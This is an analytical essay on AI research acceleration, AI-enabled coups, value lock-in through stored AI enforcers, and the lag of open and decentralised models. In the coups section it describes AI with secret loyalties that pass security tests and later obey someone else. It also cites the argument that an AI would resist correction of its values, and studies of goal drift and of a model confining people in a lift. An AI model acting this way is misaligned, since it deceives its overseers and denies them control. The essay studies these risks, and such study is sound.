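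In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

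A November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often OpenAI's agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents handled 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but 25 percent of those to write code for running finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026).

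Infobae also reports that the researchers responsible for the main training run of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. This is a small sample of self-reports, but it suggests that AI is starting to contribute to the ideas behind research, which had previously come from people.

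How far a leader could pull ahead depends on whether all this makes the models improve faster and faster. The best public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research group Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. If each point represents the same proportional gain, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a steady number of points per year is exponential growth. A follower four months behind would stay about five points behind as long as that rate held.

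METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, which seems to conflict with this. The estimate relies partly on unreleased models, which could explain the difference. But even if the speed did double, that doesn't show that growth is self-reinforcing. Progress might have sped up once, to a faster exponential, in which case a four-month lead would give a larger advantage than before, but that advantage wouldn't keep growing.

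### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, based on the relation between computing power and ECI scores. The remaining number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must make the company's whole research effort more than about 15 percent more productive.

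Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models to see how close the company is to the threshold of 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. At the threshold rate, engineers' productivity would have risen more than ninefold over those 16 points. By 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were very likely overestimating. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

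The 9 percent is an average, however, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each was worth 19 percent, enough to cross the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would cut the threshold to about 7 percent if research inputs still tripled. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so inputs may be growing faster than the model assumes, which would raise the threshold.

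The calculation gives no sign that self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but it can't show that such acceleration is far away. Two of the paper's authors judged in a note for METR (2026) that none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. A warning also might not come in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model to show that improvements can begin to compound before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without compounding.

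AI might also improve rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, but much more slowly at running a factory or a military campaign. A company could then be five times ahead on its own benchmarks without being close to five times as powerful as its rivals.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Its argument uses the same kind of curve. Suppose that each country's output follows

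*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is its output at the start and *k* is the strength of the feedback. The feedback comes from investing output in AI and robots, which do more work and produce more output. A country's *T* is then 1/(*kY*₀), so a country with twice the starting output gets there in half the time. Being larger works like having a head start, and the largest economy eventually produces nearly everything. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

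The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the rest traded with each other, they would outgrow it. To pull decisively ahead, a country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks reaching that share is plausible. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

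No country can make everything it needs, especially advanced chips, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought gives an illustrative case in which every country's output falls to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the total, and if output were doubling every year, the leader would recover quickly. It might not have to stop trading, since threatening to do so would help it negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

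Forethought takes copying more seriously. The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can imitate them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built a reasoning model using techniques from American companies. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American companies might profit most by using their AI to teach German workers how to build robots in German factories, but Germany would then have the robots and whatever they build. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies.

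Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep technology from spreading. The United States currently restricts exports of AI chips, but the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the Trump administration as establishing "global dominance through technology exports". Selling a technology to everyone can bring in a lot of money and influence, but it also helps the buyers keep up.

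A single company would face the same difficulties with fewer resources, and it would be subject to a government. Forethought considers a company outgrowing the world less likely than a country doing so, but still "strikingly plausible".

### Coups need a smaller lead

A group could take over one country without beating the whole world. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Forethought's summary of the report names the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try.

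Even dictators today need soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. The main concern in the report is that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could also build secret loyalties into a system. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and later obey someone else. And a few officials or executives could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and attacking computer systems.

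*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three forms of takeover. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build an AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

The calculations about a developer's lead apply to only some ways of seizing power. If three companies have models of similar quality, none has sole access to the most dangerous capabilities, and the others could help detect or resist a plot involving one of them. But an elected leader who replaces officials with loyal AI needs only control of the systems the government uses, whether or not their developer is ahead. The report therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. It also recommends auditing AI for secret loyalties and sharing access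 to the best models widely.

A successful coup could also make the economic route easier. Forethought doubts that American society would willingly make itself poorer and exclude friendly democracies to dominate the world. A small group that controlled the government and an obedient AI workforce might do it anyway.

### The sceptics

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could be as transformative as electricity but expect this to take decades. Inventing a method, building useful products with it and changing how organisations work are separate steps, each with its own delays. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They argue that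 even a very capable system can do only what people and institutions let it do, and that permission tends to come slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

Businesses have behaved much as this view predicts. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. But AI companies can adopt their own products faster than anyone else, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures show. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few data centres while most of the economy had barely changed.

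Wang's study of China makes him doubt that either superpower can get a decisive advantage, though he accepts that AI matters a great deal. He thinks American models are ahead, but "not by years", and that China would probably follow closely if an American lab built superintelligence. China also had more than two and a half times the electricity-generating capacity of the United States in 2024, a huge manufacturing base and many of the world's AI researchers. He would rather the two countries tried to "win the AI future" than an "AI race" with no clear finishing line. By winning the future, he means building good models and getting companies, workers and factories to use them. He complains that people who expect superintelligence lose interest in the problems of the next five or ten years.

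The table shows why a short Chinese lag does not rule out a decisive lead. If growth feeds on itself, a follower only months behind can still be badly outmatched. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* claimed that a year's delay "means irrelevance" during an intelligence explosion. He was debating under *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a post that criticises AI scenarios for leaving out open-weight models. When the post's author asked for a serious empirical or theoretical defence, the forecaster cited the project's own research on how fast AI would take off, which is a fair answer only to someone who already accepts its assumptions about speed.

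Wang himself writes that unless its advantage is "decisive immediately", the United States may not keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. That monopoly lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to take over the world. A leader in AI might be equally reluctant, or might find its advantage too narrow to use.

RAND, an American research institute, describes the same disagreement as between people who expect rivals to catch up eventually and people who think AGI could let a leader shut them out for good. How soon rivals catch up matters less than whether the leader can act before they do. Outgrowing the world economically would mean building factories, mines and power stations, which would give rivals time to copy, form trading blocs or threaten war. The sceptics' evidence about slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that route,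 but a much weaker reason to doubt a cyberattack on a rival's military command or a coup by someone who already runs a government, because neither requires thousands of firms to change how they work first.

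## Could an early outcome become permanent?

A coup or a cyberattack could decide within days who holds power. The objection to slow projects succeeds only if the result also lasts, and political victories usually don't. Empires have broken up, dictators have died and dominant companies have lost their markets. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove most of the causes of such changes. They call this lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes extremely hard to reverse.

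### Degrees of lock-in

The mildest degree is market dominance. A company can keep customers for years if they have written their software for its machines, because leaving would mean rewriting it all. This is called vendor lock-in. IBM held much of the mainframe business this way, but that didn't give it lasting control of the personal computer market.

A regime that lasts for generations is harder to escape. The Soviet Union survived for 69 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Many people have spent their whole lives under such governments.

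The strongest degree of permanence is a set of values that prevails for as long as civilisation lasts. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) takes its definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world is locked in from a given moment if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. "Global value lock-in" concerns the values of powerful actors. After that moment, they all hold values from a much smaller range than was possible before, and none is likely to leave it.

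Under this definition, an outcome can be locked in even if escape is possible. Rulers might be able to change course but never do so, which MacAskill considers one of the central cases. Because this leaves no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary influence, he prefers to talk about "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if history could easily have gone otherwise, if it lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably makes the future better or worse.

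A regime can last for centuries and still be far from permanent. If it has a 1 percent chance of falling each year, it has about an even chance of lasting 69 years. If it cuts that risk by nine-tenths, it has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 1 in 1.4 million.

### How AI could keep a regime in place

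*AGI and Lock-in* explains how a regime might get the risk that low. In MacAskill's retelling, a single power already dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution forever.

The power first has to record what the constitution means as well as its text, because later readers interpret the same text differently. The US Supreme Court allowed segregated railway carriages in 1896 and rejected segregated schools in 1954, under the same clause of the Constitution. The power would train an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then store that AI's parameters. These are numbers, so a computer can copy them exactly. The founders' successors could then no longer change the constitution just by reinterpreting it.

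The power then protects the record by keeping copies in many places, comparing them, and restoring any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of damage each year, and the power compares them annually. With five copies, the chance that most of them are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2 billion, which gives the record a better than 99.9 percent chance of lasting a million years. Fires, wars and copying errors, which destroyed much of ancient literature, would matter far less. But comparing copies can't reveal a mistake that was in the AI from the start, or one that an attacker puts into every copy at once.

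The goals of AI systems that do the daily work of government may change as the systems learn. The ruling power can periodically reload the original AI to check these systems. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

The third step replaces soldiers, police and officials with AI systems loyal to the constitution. This removes succession and defection as causes of collapse. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to continue his regime in Spain, but after Franco died in 1975, the new king backed a transition to democracy. Romania's government fell in 1989 after its army changed sides. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from people. The AI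 enforcers would also prevent armed rebellion by stopping anyone from building military AI with other loyalties.

The last step removes conquest and foreign competition, either because no outside rival remains or because defence becomes so much easier than attack that rivals cannot interfere. The regime would still face droughts, epidemics and disruptive inventions. MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage most natural threats, and inventions to become rarer as people run out of major technologies to discover.

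### Other routes to permanence

MacAskill also describes routes to permanence that don't need a constitution. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Longer biological lives would also keep the same people in power and give them more reason to hold on to it. Rulers might design new AIs or humans to approve of the existing order, and would then need little surveillance or terror. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

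Space settlement could make an early division of resources permanent, even without a dictator. If a star system is much easier to defend than to capture, whoever claims it first can keep it. Auctioning star systems wouldn't avoid the problem, because the richest bidders at the time would gain an advantage that might never end.

A ruler could gain permanent control without having it at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can probably stay in power for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. Whether their rule lasts forever depends on how fast their risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 percent per stage, they have about a 35 percent chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years, but they will eventually fall. If it starts at 10 percent and halves at each stage, they have about an 81 percent chance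 of never falling. With a constant risk, survival follows the same kind of power law as the Lindy heuristic, so even a regime that is not permanent could last far longer than any government in history.

MacAskill isn't certain that any of this will happen. He thinks the variance in how good the future could be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

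### Immortality is not enough

Other writers doubt the argument. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls MacAskill's claim that history has an early flexible period and a later rigid one "contentious". In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his own case for this century's importance and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

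The economist Robin Hanson makes a more detailed criticism in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change. Even software, which doesn't age biologically, "rots" as the systems around it change. Hanson also thinks it is easy to imagine many immortal beings competing with none in control. He concludes that the argument requires one power to both keep its values stable and take over the world, and he doubts that AI will improve fast enough for a takeover.

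Storing the original AI would give a regime some protection against changing values and decaying software. Companies' values change partly because new people join, and a company can't bring back its original founders to check on the newcomers. A regime could reload its original AI to check on later systems, as long as someone had preserved or could emulate the old hardware. Hanson doubts that designers could keep an AI's values in a separate component, but the regime could store the whole system. Decay would be a bigger danger in the first decades, when technology would be changing fastest and the regime would have to keep adapting the systems it was using.

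Surviving rivals are a more serious problem for global lock-in, but a country that can defend itself could still lock in its own regime. MacAskill adds that two countries could use AI to enforce a treaty indefinitely, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems obeyed it. Hanson's most distant rivals are aliens arriving in about a billion years, and they are an objection only to the claim that lock-in could last forever.

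### Who decides what the values require?

A regime can preserve its values perfectly and still disagree about what they require. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 controlled a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid harming people or letting them come to harm. When a couple tried to go out during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model locked them in the lift. Following the same laws, it later released them because continued confinement might do more harm than good.

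Detailed rules don't solve this. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three AI models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time. The scenarios were designed to make good values conflict, so agreement on ordinary questions is probably higher, but a constitution that lasted for centuries would have to be applied to many hard cases.

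Courts limit such disagreement through precedent and appeals. He and colleagues tried two similar methods for AI, clarifying ambiguous rules and telling the judges how to interpret them. Both methods made judgements significantly more consistent across 5,000 scenarios. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's warning that rules of interpretation "cannot eliminate, though they can diminish, these uncertainties", because those rules need interpreting too.

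This is a good objection to the idea that a document could fix the future, but it is weaker against a stored AI that has the final say. The AI might answer a new question in a way that would have horrified its makers, or give a different answer if someone worded the question differently. Its rulings could still bind everyone, leaving other people unable to change an outcome that wasn't exactly what the founders wanted.

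### When the enforcer is wrong

The enforcers might also stop pursuing the goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the goal of maximising profit in a simulated stock market, while messages and news pushed them towards cutting emissions instead. The newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, several continued its mistake. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the tests.

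The result supports checking working systems against a clean copy, since the newer models did well when they started fresh. It also reveals a danger, because a checker has to read the records of the systems it checks. The tests were short and used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about a system designed to govern for centuries.

A regime would also have to recognise when its enforcer was drifting from the goal it was given. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls it an open challenge to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives. An enforcer that never adapts may fail when circumstances change, but letting it adapt freely may lead it to gradually abandon its goal.

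*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because these states cannot threaten or imprison an AI as they can a person, and automation would leave them with many unemployed and angry citizens. The argument is strong for a government that automates its police before it can reliably control AI. It is less convincing once the government has that control, because unemployed citizens have little power against an automated army that will not change sides.

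An error in the AI's goals could become permanent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that an AI pursuing its present values has reason to resist any change to them, including a correction. The mistake would then remain after the regime's makers had lost control. Errors therefore make it harder to choose what becomes permanent, but they don't necessarily make permanence less likely.

### Rulers who keep their options open

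Rulers with the power to lock in their values might decide not to. MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator could later give up power or think hard about what to do with it. He considers this unlikely, because people who become dictators tend to want to stay in power, and no one could make them listen to opposing arguments. Well-meaning rulers might also keep power because they fear a worse group would take it.

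In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and debates its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to stop countries from competing during that debate could lock in its own values. The danger depends partly on whether people could remove the authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that handing decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

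Decay, copying mistakes and changes of mind are good reasons to doubt that any regime could last a million years, but much weaker reasons to doubt that one could last a century, since some regimes have lasted nearly that long without AI. A century of hostile rule would be long enough to destroy the value of a protocol built to last thirty years.

### The value of finishing first

If early arrangements persist, the rules and infrastructure already in place when transformative AI arrives matter more. A project might shape the next century if it is finished by then, but after that the established arrangements might leave no place for it.

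The survival model from earlier, with its chance *S* of finishing first and its carry-over *c*, can include both effects. If finishing first is worth *V* instead of 1, the expected value becomes

*SV* + (1 − *S*)*c*

With a three-year median wait and *c* = 0.5, the eight-year project had to be 1.4 times as good as the two-year one to break even. If there is a 50 percent chance that lock-in shuts out unfinished work completely, *c* falls to 0.25 and the figure rises to 2.0. If finishing before transformative AI arrives also doubles the value of either project, the figure rises to 2.6. The inputs are illustrative, but both effects favour the faster project.

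The argument assumes that an arrangement is more likely to last if it is in place early. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have benefited from this. Their liberal values have lasted for about 250 years, and could last much longer if the country wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces. But he chose a successful example, and France's constitution of 1791 collapsed within a year. The American constitution has also lasted with the help of 27 amendments, so its survival does little to support freezing the rules.

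Infrastructure usually survives because it is expensive to replace. AI that could rewrite the world's software cheaply would weaken that protection, and a dominant government could abandon a payment network it disliked. An early protocol is therefore more likely to last if powerful groups want to keep it, or if it has already affected which groups are powerful.

Work finished later may still have value, because lock-in applies to particular features of the world. A regime that permanently controls the army may not care how mail servers exchange messages. Finishing early can also do harm, because a mistake in a protocol's rules might become permanent too. Developers who rush to freeze a protocol skip some of the testing that would make it worth freezing.

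### Rules that people can leave

Ossification is also a form of lock-in, since its supporters want rules that no future majority can rewrite. Someone who fears permanent political rule might reasonably doubt that permanent code is any better.

The main difference is that users can leave. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether, the network's currency. The code had run as written, but most of the community considered the withdrawal a theft and adopted new software that reversed it. Those who objected kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, so each group could follow the rules it preferred. By contrast, the AI enforcers in MacAskill's example would watch for anyone building a rival system and stop them.

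Leaving can still be hard. After such a split, users keep their old balances on both ledgers, but they can't make shops, lenders or friends move with them. A thousand people might all prefer new rules and still stay where they are, because each would lose by moving alone. This resembles vendor lock-in, although nobody owns the network and a group that agrees to leave doesn't need permission.

The code alone can't guarantee this freedom. If a government paid wages and collected taxes only through one frozen protocol, people could no longer realistically refuse its rules. A frozen protocol could also harm people who never joined it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could let countries make irrevocable threats to retaliate against an attack. If one country put such a threat into unchangeable code, its neighbours would be in danger even if they refused to run the software.

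Users can start a new version of Ethereum only while they control computers and network connections. A world government that controlled both could stop anyone from copying the ledger and starting again, even without changing Ethereum's rules.

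## How far behind are open and decentralised AI projects, and why?

People who want an AI model that no company can withdraw need one they can run on computers they control. Nearly all of these are open-weight models that a single company trained in its own data centres and then gave away. A handful come from groups whose members pooled their computers over the internet to train a model. The best open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The models trained over the internet are years behind.

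### Measuring the lag

According to Epoch AI, open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index, the ECI, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the closed model as clearly better unless the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

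This test is generous to open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score. Six months also fits better with the average gap in scores, which was 8 points. The frontier has recently gained 14 to 16 points a year, so gaining 8 takes six or seven months. The true lag could be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

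The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025.

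The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. CAISI (2026) rated its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI also called it "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still score much lower if the best closed model has just made a big jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model already scored 60. AISI likewise warns that open models may not soon repeat the large gains in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

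More recent figures are at the upper end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in September and, for GLM-5.3, six to seven months in hacking ability in October. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so these figures don't show that open models have fallen further behind since the summer. Even a steady lag in months would mean a growing gap in capability if advances in AI sped up further advances.

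### Why followers stay close

Catching up takes much less computation than leading. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train Grok 4, a closed model released in July 2025. Six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open model that scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and took about 1/86 as much computation to train. Epoch labels its Grok 4 figure speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. But OpenAI's GPT-5 also took about eleven times as much computation as Kimi K2.5, and it scored less than two points higher.

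Followers save some of this effort by copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error that produced those answers. In 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to generate about 800,000 examples for training smaller models. One of these smaller models solved 73 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same model by trial and error instead.

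A follower can distil only from a model it can query. If the leaders hide their models' reasoning, block suspicious accounts or keep their best models for internal use, distillation becomes harder. The lag therefore depends partly on how much access the leaders give to their models.

Followers can also improve a model they already have. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and attributed "every gain" to post-training, according to the announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is further training after a model has learned to predict text, often on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Z.ai could therefore improve its model without repeating the long initial training.

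### Who pays for open models

Companies fund nearly all of the strong open models. They include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the United States, and Mistral in France. Investors or other businesses cover the cost, and a free model can bring these companies cloud customers, attract developers or undercut a rival.

Open models appeal to users partly because of their price. AISI calculated that a long hacking test that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the newest open models can do many of the coding and office tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. But anyone with the chips can sell access to an open model, so its developer has to compete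 with firms that paid nothing to train it.

A company that releases one model's weights can keep the next model closed. Alibaba released the weights of a large Qwen model in July 2025, but in March 2026 it offered the more capable Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. It can't take back copies of the earlier model that people have already downloaded. An open-weight model therefore passes Buterin's walkaway test in the sense that it keeps working if its maker disappears, but it stops improving unless somebody else can afford to train it further.

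### The bandwidth problem

A decentralised project that doesn't want to depend on these companies has to train its own models, and ordinary internet connections make that difficult. During training, each computer works through some examples and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The computers normally combine their adjustments after every step so that they all continue with the same model. Data centres do this over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in the usual way over such home connections would take 5,000 years.

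In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own data, for up to 500 steps. It then calculates how much the model's parameters have changed. The sites exchange these changes, average them, apply the average to the shared model and begin another round.

Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and each takes 16 bits. One full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes 1,600 seconds over a link of 1 gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the share of time lost to communication is:

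| Exchange | Training between exchanges | Transfer time | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 10 s | 1,600 s | 99% |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 5,000 s | 1,600 s | 24% |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 5,000 s | 400 s | 7% |

The calculation assumes that every site is equally fast, that the link always runs at full speed, and that each site sends its changes only once. Common ways of averaging across many sites send about twice as much data, which would raise the 7 percent to 14. But a site can keep training while it sends, which reduces the delay. Over a slower link, such as a home connection uploading 60 megabits per second, even the compressed exchange would take 57 percent of the time.

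Stronger compression is possible because most changes are small. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a run that divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every change at 32 bits, a 146-fold reduction. In the example above, a site could upload its changes in 22 seconds. Each site also stores what it left out and adds most of it to later rounds, so small changes in the same direction add up and are eventually sent.

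Less communication between sites makes learning less efficient, because each site's copy of the model diverges from the others. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo hurts performance as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the same factor applied to each further eightfold increase, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to match its performance, though nobody has tested this at such a scale.

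### Splitting the model and sharing the practice

Another limitation of DiLoCo is that every site has to hold the whole model. The start-up Pluralis Research divides the model between participants instead. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model cut into seven stages. A computer with a single graphics card can hold one stage, process a batch of text and pass the result to the next stage. Pluralis compresses these results about a hundredfold. Several computers hold copies of each stage, so work can continue if one drops out. These computers average a small fraction of their parameters in the background.

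Post-training by trial and error suits the internet better than the first stage of training. Participants can download the current model, generate attempts at problems and send back only the text, without waiting for each other. Prime Intellect, another start-up, used more than 800 participating computers in this way to turn a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba into INTELLECT-2. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the Alibaba model, although they say this kind of post-training in general may be at fault.

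### The record so far

The table compares four training runs carried out over the internet with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in July 2023. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. The computation figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B assume six operations per parameter per token, a standard rule of thumb.

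| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Open to anyone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10²² | No | 33% on MMLU |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | No | 24% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Yes | 67% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | Yes | Close to a central run |
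| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | No | 66% on MMLU |

Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, is the most impressive of these. It matched Llama 2 70B on MMLU and did slightly worse on some tests of common sense. But Llama 2 was then 32 months old. Llama 2 scores 113 on the ECI, while the best closed model in March scored about 158, and the gap between open-weight and closed models was 8 points. Covenant-72B also benefited from newer data and training recipes, so its parity with Llama 2 doesn't show that internet training is as efficient as central training.

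The Pluralis run is a better comparison because Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model centrally. Over 40 days, the 330 participating computers, mostly with consumer graphics cards, between them joined more than 600 times and left more than 600 times. The distributed model's errors stayed close to the reference model's, but the network processed only 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a central cluster would have.

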